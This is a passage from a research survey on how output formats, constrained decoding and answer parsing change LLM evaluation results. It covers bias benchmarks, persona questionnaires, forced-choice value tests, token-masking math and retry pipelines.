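The one-word limit on the chat answers was also a format, and it affected the results too. Parikh later removed the limit and took the first answer in each reply. The most common answers mostly stayed the same, with "oak" making up 94% of tree answers with the limit and 95% without it. But the models' order from most to least distinctive changed considerably, with a rank correlation of only 0.58 between the two versions. The limit also favored painters known by a single name. "Picasso" made up 59% of the one-word answers, while the most common answer without the limit was Vincent van Gogh.

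Reasoning had a larger effect than JSON. In 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning. A difference in reasoning settings can therefore make one model look more conventional than another.

### Multiple choice, rating scales and open answers

A model might hold more firmly to an opinion or a judgment about people than to an arbitrary choice of tree. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models with multiple-choice questions, rating scales and open answers. The 360 questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and half of them don't give enough information to answer. For example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a math class, and the question is who is bad at math.

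The correct answer to such a question is that nobody can tell, so there is an answer key. The bias score, however, depends on whom a model names when it should name no one:

bias = 100 × (share of answers that name someone) × (2 × share of those that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model names someone 40% of the time and follows the stereotype in 70% of those answers, its score is 100 × 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3), or +16. The table gives the scores for these questions and how often each model correctly identified the answer as undetermined.

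| Model | Bias, multiple choice | Bias, rating scale | Bias, open answers | "Undetermined", multiple choice | "Undetermined", open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 | 50.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 | 79.0% | 66.3% |

Mistral had the highest bias score in multiple choice and the lowest in open answers, and Gemma had the reverse. Mistral scored only slightly higher than Llama in multiple choice, but it went from 5.6 points above Gemma in that format to 7.8 points below it in open answers.

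Mistral's bias score fell in open answers because it almost stopped naming anyone. The published figures imply that when it did name someone, it followed the stereotype about 72% of the time in multiple choice and 78% in open answers, though the second figure rests on only about 90 answers. Gemma named someone more often in open answers but followed the stereotype less, about 64% of the time instead of 76%. The bias score combines how often a model names someone with how often that choice follows the stereotype, and the format affected both. Grading may also have contributed, because another language model sorted the open answers and sometimes marked one as undetermined when it wasn't.

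On the rating scale, each model rated its agreement with statements such as "The boy is bad at math". Gemma strongly favored the stereotype in 24% of its ratings, but equally extreme ratings in the other direction cancelled these out, so its score of −0.1 suggests no bias. Strong disagreement might also be a way of rejecting an unanswerable question. Two models may also use the same scale differently, which is a problem of measurement invariance.

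Even the order of the options changed the score. On questions about people described by labels such as "the man" and "the woman", Mistral's multiple-choice score was +7.4 when the options were ordered undetermined, male, female, and +30.7 when they were ordered male, undetermined, female.

Merzlyakova and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the American public's on 158 survey questions about gender, which have no right answer. On their distance measure, where 0 means identical answers, Mistral was closest to the public in multiple choice (0.306) and Gemma was farthest (0.371). On the rating scale, Gemma was closest (0.157) and Mistral was farthest (0.233).

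This reversal is harder to interpret because the task and the calculation changed along with the format. In multiple choice, a model picked one option. On the rating scale, it rated every option separately, and the researchers converted the average ratings into shares. A model that gave every option a middling rating would get even shares, which could match a divided public more closely than the answers of a model that always picks the same option. Merzlyakova and colleagues acknowledge that changing the format can also change the decision a model is making.

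Open answers don't always make models look milder. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared eleven models with people. No model differed significantly from human judgments on a rating scale, but nine did in open answers, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions on rights more often than people did. A researcher who used only the rating scale could have concluded that the models agree with people about restricting rights.

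Some decisions seem to be less sensitive to format. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories would sway eight models' decisions to approve or deny a case. The stories shifted outcomes by an average of less than one percentage point in both JSON and free text, though opposite shifts in different models could have cancelled out. These decisions also followed rules, which makes them more like questions with a right answer. The test measured only the stories' influence, so it doesn't show that each model approved equally many cases in both formats.

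### Personas against equivalent prompts

The effect of format is easier to judge when compared with the effect of something that should change the answers, such as a persona. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) asked 13 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to complete personality questionnaires in character as five different people. The answers should change with the persona but not with a rewording that keeps the same meaning.

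The researchers wrote five descriptions of each persona and combined them with five versions of the task instruction, five wordings of each questionnaire item and five sets of option symbols, such as 1–5, A–E or I–V. This gave 3,125 prompts per item. They used the probabilities the models assigned to the options, so they didn't need to sample answers repeatedly.

On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, two equivalent prompts for the same persona gave answers that differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 steps on a five-point scale, depending on the model. To compare this with the effect of the personas, Schwager and colleagues calculated an artifact share:

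artifact share = variation explained by equivalent prompts / (variation explained by equivalent prompts + variation explained by personas)

If the equivalent versions explained 15% of the variation in answers and the personas explained 10%, the versions' share of the explained variation would be 60%. The actual share was above one half for most models and most items. The personas mattered more in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters the versions' share was above one half for some items.

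That comparison is somewhat biased against the personas, since it compares one source of variation with four. The personas also contain little information about the traits in the questionnaire. One describes a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who enjoys photography and yoga, which gives little indication of whether she is talkative. Some of the rewordings meant to be equivalent also change the meaning slightly. The original persona puts off financial reviews, while one rewording mentions "financial struggles". These differences matter less because rewording the personas had one of the smaller effects.

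The instructions and option symbols usually had the largest effects. Llama models were especially sensitive to the symbols, and Qwen models to the instructions. Changing the symbols from numbers to letters would therefore probably shift Llama's answers more than Qwen's, and so change the difference between the two. The study doesn't show whether large commercial models have the same problem.

### When a form leaves no room to decline

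A model writing prose can say that the answer depends on the situation, that it doesn't know or that it would rather not answer, but a required field with the options "weak", "medium" and "strong" doesn't allow any of these responses.

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave five open models a questionnaire about whether people focus more on making gains or avoiding losses. When the prompt asked for JSON, none of the models refused to answer. The researchers used this prompt in their other experiments because it left the fewest answers to discard. But refusals and apologies made up at most 0.19% of answers even with the plainest prompt, and extra instructions without JSON cut them to 0.04% or less. The result therefore fits the worry that asking for JSON suppresses refusals, but is weak evidence for it.

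Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, made declining the correct response. Models read a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in JSON with required fields and no such option. These are the percentages of answers that made up a reaction:

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
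|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus behaved almost identically in prose but were 87 points apart when the fields were required. Haiku made up far more than GPT-5.5 in prose and far less in the required form. Models sometimes still refused when a field was required. Haiku wrote prose instead of the JSON the prompt demanded all 40 times, and Opus did so 39 times out of 53. Telling GPT-5.5 not to guess made no difference in the required form.

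Usman ran GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their makers' coding tools, which may have affected how readily they broke the format. The behavior also depended on the task. In a similar test with a support call that nobody had transcribed, Sonnet refused to fill in the form in all 20 cases. GPT-5.5 always gave the customer a mood, such as "frustrated", because that field was a menu. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted any text, so it could write that none was available.

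Adding an option to decline is therefore sensible, but it doesn't help every model. All nine open models that Usman tested still made up a reaction at least 60% of the time when they could have chosen "insufficient evidence". TriEx's form let models decline in the field for opponent profiles but not in the hand rating.

Models differ in how often they decline to answer. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English. When a model failed to choose an option, they asked again, up to five attempts in all. The share of items still unanswered after these attempts ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of unanswered items was enough to identify the model 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

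Some of these gaps were empty or unreadable replies rather than refusals, and a 32-token limit may have cut off other replies. The retries also hid any refusal followed by an answer on a later attempt. But a form that forced every model to answer every item would have erased a large, repeatable difference between the models.

### Does a forced choice reveal a preference or produce one?

A model that writes about both sides may still lean toward one, and a forced choice could reveal which. But the forced choice could also make a model with no preference pick a side.

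The best evidence that forced choices reveal something comes from *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026). Eight models judged the actions in up to 105 short stories, in six languages. In one version they answered in a free sentence, and in another they chose a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did". The researchers varied the order of the statements and the wording of the question so that a habit of picking the second option would average out.

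Across the stories, judgments from letter answers and from free sentences had a median correlation of 0.92. Letters gave a clear judgment 99% of the time, and sentences 85%. Letters also made the models easier to tell apart. After subtracting what the models had in common, the researchers matched each model's judgments in one language to the most similar set in any other language or model. The closest match came from the same model 39 times out of 48 with letters and 15 times with free sentences, compared with about 5 expected by chance. On this evidence, a forced choice preserves most judgments and makes differences between models easier to detect.

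But the correlation leaves out the 15% of free sentences that took no clear side, and these are the cases in which a forced choice is most likely to produce a preference. The correlation is also higher because all the models condemned the worst acts and accepted the harmless ones. Recognizing a model across languages shows that its letter choices are consistent, but that consistency could come from how it handles lettered options.

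Short answers can also be misread. After a negative question such as "Do you not agree?", a "yes" can mean agreement or disagreement. Huang and colleagues used a fixed rule to interpret the opening "yes" or "no" of each reply, then compared it with the rest of the reply. The two conflicted in 31% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3% for plain ones. A format that kept only the opening word would have removed the text that explains it.

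The argument that forced choices produce preferences rests on how models respond when they can give a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral, and a forced choice would have counted each of them as a preference.

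Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's stated values with its choices in 3,000 dilemmas that forced it to act. When the models also had to pick one value over another in stating their values, Llama 3.1 405B's stated ranking correlated at only about 0.2 with the ranking from its choices. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer neutrally and the researchers counted only clear preferences. This suggests that many of the forced answers about values were noise, but that the forced choices in the dilemmas weren't arbitrary, since the clear preferences predicted them fairly well.

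A neutral option can also distort answers. A model that has learned to avoid taking sides may choose "depends" even when it would act the same way every time. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, many models chose them so often that the correlation fell to around zero. Survey researchers have the same difficulty with people. *GYROval* (2026) quotes one who warned that forced-choice formats "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

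A forced choice probably reveals a preference when a model has one and produces an answer anyway when it doesn't. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by changing the order of the options. If the answer changes with the order, as Mistral's often did, it is poor evidence of a preference. A consistent answer can also mislead. Claude Fable 5 chose "cerulean" every time in JSON and never in chat, so rerunning only the JSON prompt would have made an effect of the format look like a firm preference.

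The rules of poker force a player to act, so a model's choice to fold, call or raise is a real decision even if it had no strong preference. But the rules don't require a player to rate the risk from an opponent. If a model has no view about that risk, a required field will usually produce one, and in a template like TriEx's, the model reads its own rating before it acts.

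## How token masking changes the odds between decisions

Constrained decoding can change how often a model picks each of two valid actions. If a model often writes something invalid after "raise" but never after "call", blocking the invalid tokens produces a higher share of raises than appears among the valid answers it writes without constraints.

### The masking formula

Let P(y) be the probability that a model writes the complete output y when nothing is blocked. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the tokens before it. Under constrained decoding, the software adds up the probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step t, and this sum is Z_t. It then sets the other tokens to zero (token masking) and divides the allowed ones by Z_t, so that they sum to 1 again. Over an output of T tokens these divisions multiply, so a valid output has the probability

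P_C(y) = P(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

If the model assigns zero probability to invalid tokens at a step, Z_t is 1 and the mask changes nothing there. Two valid outputs can pass through different steps, so their probabilities can be divided by different amounts.

Another way to get valid output is to keep the model's probabilities for whole outputs and discard the invalid ones. If V is the total probability of all valid outputs, then

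P(y | valid) = P(y) / V

Here every valid output has the same divisor, so the odds between any two of them stay as they were.

Suppose a model's first token is CALL with probability 0.30, RAISE with probability 0.50, or something invalid with probability 0.20. CALL is a complete answer, but RAISE needs an amount, and the model writes a valid one only 20% of the time.

| Decision | First token | Valid ending | Complete valid output | Share, conditioned on validity | Share, token masking |
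|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALL | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 75% | 37.5% |
| RAISE | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 25% | 62.5% |

Valid outputs have a total probability of 0.40, and calls account for 0.30 of that, or 75%. Under masking, Z_1 is 0.80, so the probability of CALL is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%. Valid raises also require a second step, where Z_2 is 0.20, so their probability is 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.20), or 62.5%. Once the model has written RAISE, the software makes it finish with a valid amount and never goes back to change the first word.

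The model's true rate of calling may not be 75%. Masking preserves the odds between the two first words, while conditioning preserves the odds between complete valid answers. Which is closer to the model's decisions depends on how the invalid raises continued. If most of them were "RAISE eighty" where the schema required digits, those answers were decisions to raise, and masking is closer. If they continued "RAISE would be reckless here", the first word was not a decision to raise, and masking turns it into one.

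Whether two models look alike can depend on the method. The three models below are invented, and Model A is the one from the example.

| Model | CALL | RAISE | Valid ending after RAISE | Calls, conditioned | Calls, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 75% | 37.5% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 40% | 37.5% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 75% | 75% |

Models A and B have identical results under masking but differ by 35 points when conditioned on validity. Masking also produces a 37.5-point difference between models A and C, whose results are identical when conditioned on validity.

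### Grammar-aligned decoding

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to sample from the conditioned distribution while still guaranteeing valid output. They need the probability that the model, without masking, would finish a partial output validly, which they call expected future grammaticality. Multiplying each token's probability by this second probability gives the right odds. In the poker example, that is 0.30 × 1 for CALL and 0.50 × 0.20 for RAISE, or 3 to 1. Masking in effect sets expected future grammaticality to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely the model is to write it.

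One experiment tested token masking with a grammar that allows either 00000 or any five-digit binary string that begins with 1. The model was about equally likely to begin with 0 or 1, but very unlikely to continue from 0 to 00000. Under masking, every output that began with 0 had to become 00000. Only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, although strings ending in 1 held most of the model's probability among valid strings. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a simpler version in which both digits are always equally likely. There are 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but masking produces it half the time.

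The simplest way to sample from the conditioned distribution is to let the model answer freely and retry whenever the output is invalid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that this method is exact but has no limit on the number of attempts. The poker model would need 2.5 attempts on average, while a model that fills in a long form correctly 1% of the time would need 100. A researcher who requests JSON and reruns the model until the answer is valid is using this method. On the poker hand, that researcher would see the model call 75% of the time, while a colleague who enforced the schema on the same model with the same prompt would see it call 37.5% of the time.

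Park and colleagues' algorithm learns from its earlier samples which beginnings rarely lead to valid outputs, and it approaches the conditioned distribution as samples accumulate. But Özgü and colleagues found it up to 20 times slower than masking. They trained a small model to predict the correction from information the masking software already has. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking and brought the outputs about four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution, measured by KL divergence. They tested it on formulas and database queries, so its effect on choices such as calling or raising is unknown. Widely used tools such as XGrammar and Outlines apply plain masking.

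### Masking and the correct answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay fixed and the answer is valid under the schema. This follows from the masking formula, which divides P(y) by the product of the Z_t terms. Each Z_t is a sum of probabilities, so it is greater than 0 and at most 1, and so is their product. Dividing by that product can only raise P(y) or leave it the same. P(y) rises if, at any step of the correct answer, the mask removes a token that the model might have written.

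The poker example satisfies the theorem. If calling is correct, masking increases the probability of a valid call from 0.30 to 0.375. But it also increases the probability of a valid raise from 0.10 to 0.625, a gain seven times as large. A valid call was three times as likely as a valid raise before masking, but is less likely afterwards. The theorem covers only how the probability of one answer changes, so it doesn't limit how much a competing answer can gain.

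Whether masking improves accuracy also depends on the baseline. The proof counts every invalid output as a wrong answer, so masking raises accuracy from 30% to 37.5%. A researcher who reran invalid answers would get the correct call 75% of the time without masking, so masking would halve the accuracy.

The condition that the correct answer must be valid can fail because of ordinary formatting. Some models wrap their JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of lines that mark text as code. If the scoring program accepts fenced answers but the schema doesn't allow the fence, the mask blocks answers that would have counted as correct.

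Nguyen and colleagues also broke the condition deliberately. They asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only substitutes, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" or "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, whereas restricting the models to the two original labels had barely changed it. When a mask removes the word a model would have used, the model's weak preferences among the remaining words decide the answer, and those preferences don't always favor the same decision. A poker schema that allowed "pass" but not "fold" might have a similar effect on a model that would have written "fold".

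### A limit on how far masking can shift a decision

The same inequality limits the distortion. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid output, and everything the valid outputs gain comes from the invalid ones. So for any decision A, such as folding,

P(A) ≤ P_C(A) ≤ P(A) + P(invalid)

where P(A) is the probability of a valid fold without masking. If a model produces invalid output 2% of the time when the prompt only requests the format, enforcing the format can raise its folding rate by at most 2 points. In the poker example the invalid outputs add up to 60%, which leaves room for a large shift. The conditioned share lies within the same limits, so the two methods nearly agree for any model that rarely breaks the format. This is probably why enforcement added so little to the request in Parikh's one-word test.

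A researcher can therefore find the largest possible distortion by running the same prompt with the same sampling settings but without enforcement, and counting as invalid every answer the mask would have blocked. An ordinary JSON validator can miss some of these answers, because some software also enforces a field order or spacing style.

One published result exceeds the limit. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting. When the prompt requested JSON, every answer matched the schema and 91.5% had the right details. When the software enforced the schema, every answer still matched it, but only 48.0% had the right details. Almost all the errors were wrong durations that a calendar program would have accepted, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

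If every unenforced answer was already valid, a mask that blocked only invalid answers should have changed almost nothing. Switching to enforcement clearly changed the model's answers, so the two conditions must also have differed in some other way. The software may have blocked spacing or an order of fields that the validator accepted. The prompts may also have differed, since the one Ray prints doesn't list the required fields, yet the model supplied all of them without enforcement.

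### Request against enforcement

Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts with and without constrained decoding to find out whether requesting a format or enforcing it reduces accuracy more. They compared both conditions with freeform answers in 72 combinations of open-weight model, reasoning task and format. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 of them. In 36 of these, the change appeared even when the prompt only requested the format, and in 3 it appeared only under enforcement. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6.

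Verma reached the opposite conclusion from three models and 200 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Freeform | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Qwen's lead over Llama is 7 points with freeform answers, about 15 when the prompt asks for JSON, and about 39 when the software enforces it. Most of the final gap comes from enforcement.

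The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Both tested Qwen3-8B and found that enforcement lowered its average score only slightly (by about 2 points across Lee and colleagues' tasks and formats). Verma's case against enforcement rests mainly on results from Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues didn't test, and he describes the gpt-oss result as noisy.

The masking formula also implies that, if the prompt and sampling settings were the same in both conditions, enforcement could not have lowered the share of Llama's answers that were both correct and allowed by the grammar. In that case, the share was at most about 55% when Verma only requested JSON, and at least about 25 points of Llama's accuracy came from answers that the grammar would have blocked. Llama may, for example, have worked through the problem in prose before writing the JSON. The loss in accuracy would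 then come from removing that working, which is a serious problem but a different one from distorted odds between valid answers.

Whether enforcement looks harmful depends heavily on how researchers score unenforced answers that break the format. Ray's study tested simple arithmetic with prompts that requested JSON. Without enforcement, the three smallest models scored 32.2% if correct answers in malformed JSON counted, and 3.3% if the JSON also had to be valid. With enforcement, they scored 5.3%, which is a loss of about 27 percentage points by the first scoring method and a gain of 2 by the second.

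When output was malformed, Lee and colleagues searched the text for an answer to score, while Nguyen and colleagues counted it as wrong. On school mathematics in JSON, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in Nguyen and colleagues' tests rose from 42.1% to 71.8% when the software enforced the format and required a whole number. Without enforcement, only 58.7% of its answers were readable. A similar Llama model in Verma's tests lost 25 points on the same kind of problem.

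The average drop of 1.6 points in Lee and colleagues' results also hides large effects of enforcement that differ between models. In competition mathematics, SmolLM3-3B beat Nemotron 3 Nano by about 61% to 47% when the prompt requested LaTeX. When the software also enforced it, Nemotron led by about 68% to 56%. Enforcement alone reversed the ranking and shifted the gap between the models by 25 points.

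### A failure in one model

The largest effect of enforcement in Lee and colleagues' study separates two models from the same company. These are the scores of GPT-5-nano and its successor on competition mathematics:

| Model | Freeform | XML requested | XML enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 88.2% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.9% | 86.2% | 29.5% |

The models are practically tied until the software enforces XML. GPT-5.4-nano then writes 50 to 90 tokens instead of 130 to 200 and often puts a placeholder where the answer should be. One answer field contained "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The output is valid XML, so it would pass a test that checked only the format.

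GPT-5.4-nano had no such trouble with enforced JSON, scoring about 2 points above its freeform level, but it lost almost 29 points with enforced LaTeX. Lee and colleagues suggest that its training in structured output concentrated on JSON. That would explain why a newer model does worse than an older one, but they can't check without access to the training.

The XML grammar also prohibited angle brackets inside the text, so neither model could write an inequality in the usual way. This format rule blocks correct mathematics, but it can't explain the gap, since GPT-5-nano worked under the same rule. The provider's service may do more than mask tokens when a user turns enforcement on, so a researcher outside the company can measure the effect of the setting but can't attribute all of it to masking.

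An evaluator who used only enforced XML would report that GPT-5-nano is almost three times as accurate as its successor. The same failure would be harder to spot in a poker study, because a model could write "evaluate the pot odds" in the reasoning field without evaluating them and still choose a valid action.

### When the mask removes a decision entirely

Sometimes the mask blocks every way of expressing a decision. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave models business tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. The models could call tools to search for it. The researchers ran each model five times with tools alone, with an enforced answer schema alone, and with both.

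All six open-weight models called a tool in every run with tools alone and in no run with both. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the study, called tools in every run under either condition. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but a drop from every run to none in six models is very unlikely to be chance.

Li and colleagues traced the cause to the serving software. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag whose first character is "<", but when the answer must be a JSON object, it has to begin with "{". The mask therefore set the probability of starting a tool call to zero. (A JSON string can contain "<", but by then the model is writing its answer and can no longer make a call.) Changing the number of schema fields, instructing the model to use a tool, and using a setting meant to make tool use compulsory made no difference. Further training on 6,000 examples didn't help either,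 because training changes the probabilities the model assigns, and the mask then overrides them.

The open-weight models still had to give answers that fit the schema. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists, and Qwen3.5-122B presented invented material as search results. Some answers included a field stating that a search was needed. These models had searched every time the software allowed it, but a researcher who saw only these answers could conclude that they were careless or dishonest about their sources and that GPT-5.4-mini was more diligent. It is unclear why GPT-5.4-mini was unaffected, though its provider may apply the schema only to the final answer.

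When Li and colleagues let the model call tools first and enforced the schema in a second pass, the rate of tool use returned to 100% and the answers still matched the schema.

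## How parsing and repair turn invalid outputs into model differences

When the software doesn't enforce a format, some answers will break it, and the researcher has to decide what to do with them. A program usually looks for the answer in the text (extraction) and checks it against the schema and the rules of the task (validation). If the check fails, the program may ask the model again (retry), correct the answer (repair), fill in a preset value (a default) or drop the case (deletion). Models break formats at different rates and in different ways, so any of these steps can make two models' results differ even when their decisions are the same.

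### An illegal check becomes a fold

In poker, checking means staying in the hand without betting, and it is legal only when there is no bet to match. TriEx's prompt explains this, but if a model still writes CHECK when facing a bet, the software folds its hand. The software also moves an illegal raise to the nearest legal amount, and turns a raise into a call when raising isn't possible. Wang and colleagues write that these conversions preserve the model's "intended decision semantics". That is reasonable for most raises, but not for CHECK, which is a choice to stay in the hand. The model may have overlooked the bet, in which case nobody knows whether it would have called or folded.

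Suppose models A and B each face a bet 1,000 times, and both choose to fold 400 times, call 450 times and raise 150 times. Model A always writes a legal action. Model B writes CHECK instead of CALL 100 times, so 10% of its written actions are illegal.

| What the software does with illegal checks | A folds | B folds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns them into folds (TriEx's rule) | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
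| Turns them into calls | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Drops them | 40% | 44.4% | 4.4 points |
| Asks the model again | 40% | 40% to 50% | 0 to 10 points |

Under TriEx's rule, model B looks more cautious than model A, although it meant to fold just as often. Dropping the illegal checks also inflates B's folding rate, because B meant to call in every dropped case.

The false folds would affect other measurements too. Opponents' profiles would describe B as a player who gives up easily, and the other models would read those profiles in later hands. An auditor that saw a recorded fold alongside B's reasons for checking would probably call the explanation unfaithful.

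TriEx's template asks for the intended type of action before the JSON, so anyone with the logs should be able to count how often a model named a check and the software folded instead. The appendix with the conversion rules doesn't report this count. If it is close to zero for all six models, the rule did not meaningfully distort the comparison.

### Finding the answer in the text

The choice of extraction rule can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma scored one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.4%, and taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Under that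 rule, a model that writes out its sums would probably score lower than an equally accurate model that explains them in words.

Lee and colleagues found that their extraction rules exaggerated how much structured formats lowered scores. On competition mathematics, the rules rejected correct answers written in an unexpected way, such as "10%" where the answer key had "10", or "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it had "3,5,7". When the researchers had a language model compare each answer with the key instead, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

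They also compared the two scoring methods for each format, using all ten models and prompts that requested the format without enforcing it. Their counts imply these accuracies:

| Format | Scored by rules | Scored by a model | Loss by rules | Loss by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform | 80.3% | 83.5% | | |
| JSON | 74.4% | 78.7% | 5.9 points | 4.8 points |
| XML | 74.8% | 79.5% | 5.5 points | 4.0 points |
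| Markdown | 71.9% | 82.3% | 8.4 points | 1.2 points |
| LaTeX | 73.9% | 79.6% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |

Markdown goes from the most harmful format to the least harmful solely because of the scoring. The same scoring rules could also penalize a model that tends to use Markdown without being asked.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompts that other researchers have reported comes from scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge,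 which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

Model rankings also became more stable. On the same questions, the average correlation between rankings from pairs of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On competition mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, because the conventional scoring there used careful rules for recognizing equivalent expressions.

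Not all of this improvement came from reading answers better. On the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities the model gave to the options instead of reading a written reply, so switching to a judge also changed how the researchers obtained the answer. The two methods scored the same replies on only two of the six tests. Switching to a judge made no difference on the mathematics test, but on the test that asked questions about stories, it raised the correlation between rankings from 0.59 to 0.87.

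Some sensitivity to the template also remained, and better scoring can't remove it. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test, with each question asked in all 12 templates. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of the graduate-level science questions.

Extraction also affects judgments that have no right answer. Huang and colleagues collected replies to negative questions, and judgments read from the opening "yes" or "no" had a median correlation of only 0.67 with judgments read from the whole sentence. The whole-sentence readings came from a language model, which also made mistakes. When the two readings conflicted, further checks supported the whole-sentence reading at least 93% of the time for negative questions, but only about half the time for plain ones.

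### Validation and retries

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) followed nearly 4,000 answers from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through validation and retries. (He and Luv Verma are different researchers.) The models answered each question in three steps: they named the people or things involved, listed facts about them and gave an answer. The prompt included a schema for each step, but nothing forced the output to match it. When an answer failed validation, the software sent the model the error message and let it try up to three more times.

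Of the 1,126 failures, 60.5% were JSON inside a Markdown code fence, although the prompt told the models not to use one. Another 23.4% broke a length limit, 11.2% contained an identifier that didn't match the required pattern, and 3.4% were copies of the schema instead of answers. The rest had prose before the JSON, a value that wasn't one of the allowed options, or unreadable JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures, so the overall failure rate of 28% is a poor measure of how often the other eight models failed.

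Models with similar failure rates failed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed on 13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0% of attempts. GPT-4o-mini's most common problem was malformed identifiers, Sonnet's was text that was too long, and GPT-4o's was copying the schema. A program that shortened long text would fix most of Sonnet's failures but none of GPT-4o's.

How reliable a model looks also depends on when the researcher counts invalid outputs. The figures below are shares of all steps, calculated from Amit Verma's counts.

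| Model | Valid at first attempt | First attempt, fences removed | Valid after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.0% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 54.9% | 94.9% |

The gap between Opus and Haiku is 95 points on the first attempt, 40 after the software removes the fences, and 5 after retries. A researcher who dropped every invalid first answer would have no data for Haiku.

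Retries still left gaps in Haiku's data. In 24 of its 166 runs, one step used up all its attempts, and the last answer exceeded a length limit each time. Leaving out these unfinished runs would therefore remove some of Haiku's wordiest answers. The error messages contributed to the problem because, when a fenced answer was also too long, Haiku received only an error about unreadable JSON and had to fix the fence before it could receive the length error. In 23 of the 24 cases, it received the length error only once before its last attempt.

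Retries also mean that the models no longer receive the same text. Only a model that gives an invalid output gets an error message, and the message may change its choice as well as its format. A poker model that gets the message "you must fold, call or raise" might fold a hand it would otherwise have called. Amit Verma's software included the error message in every retry, so his data can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of another try.

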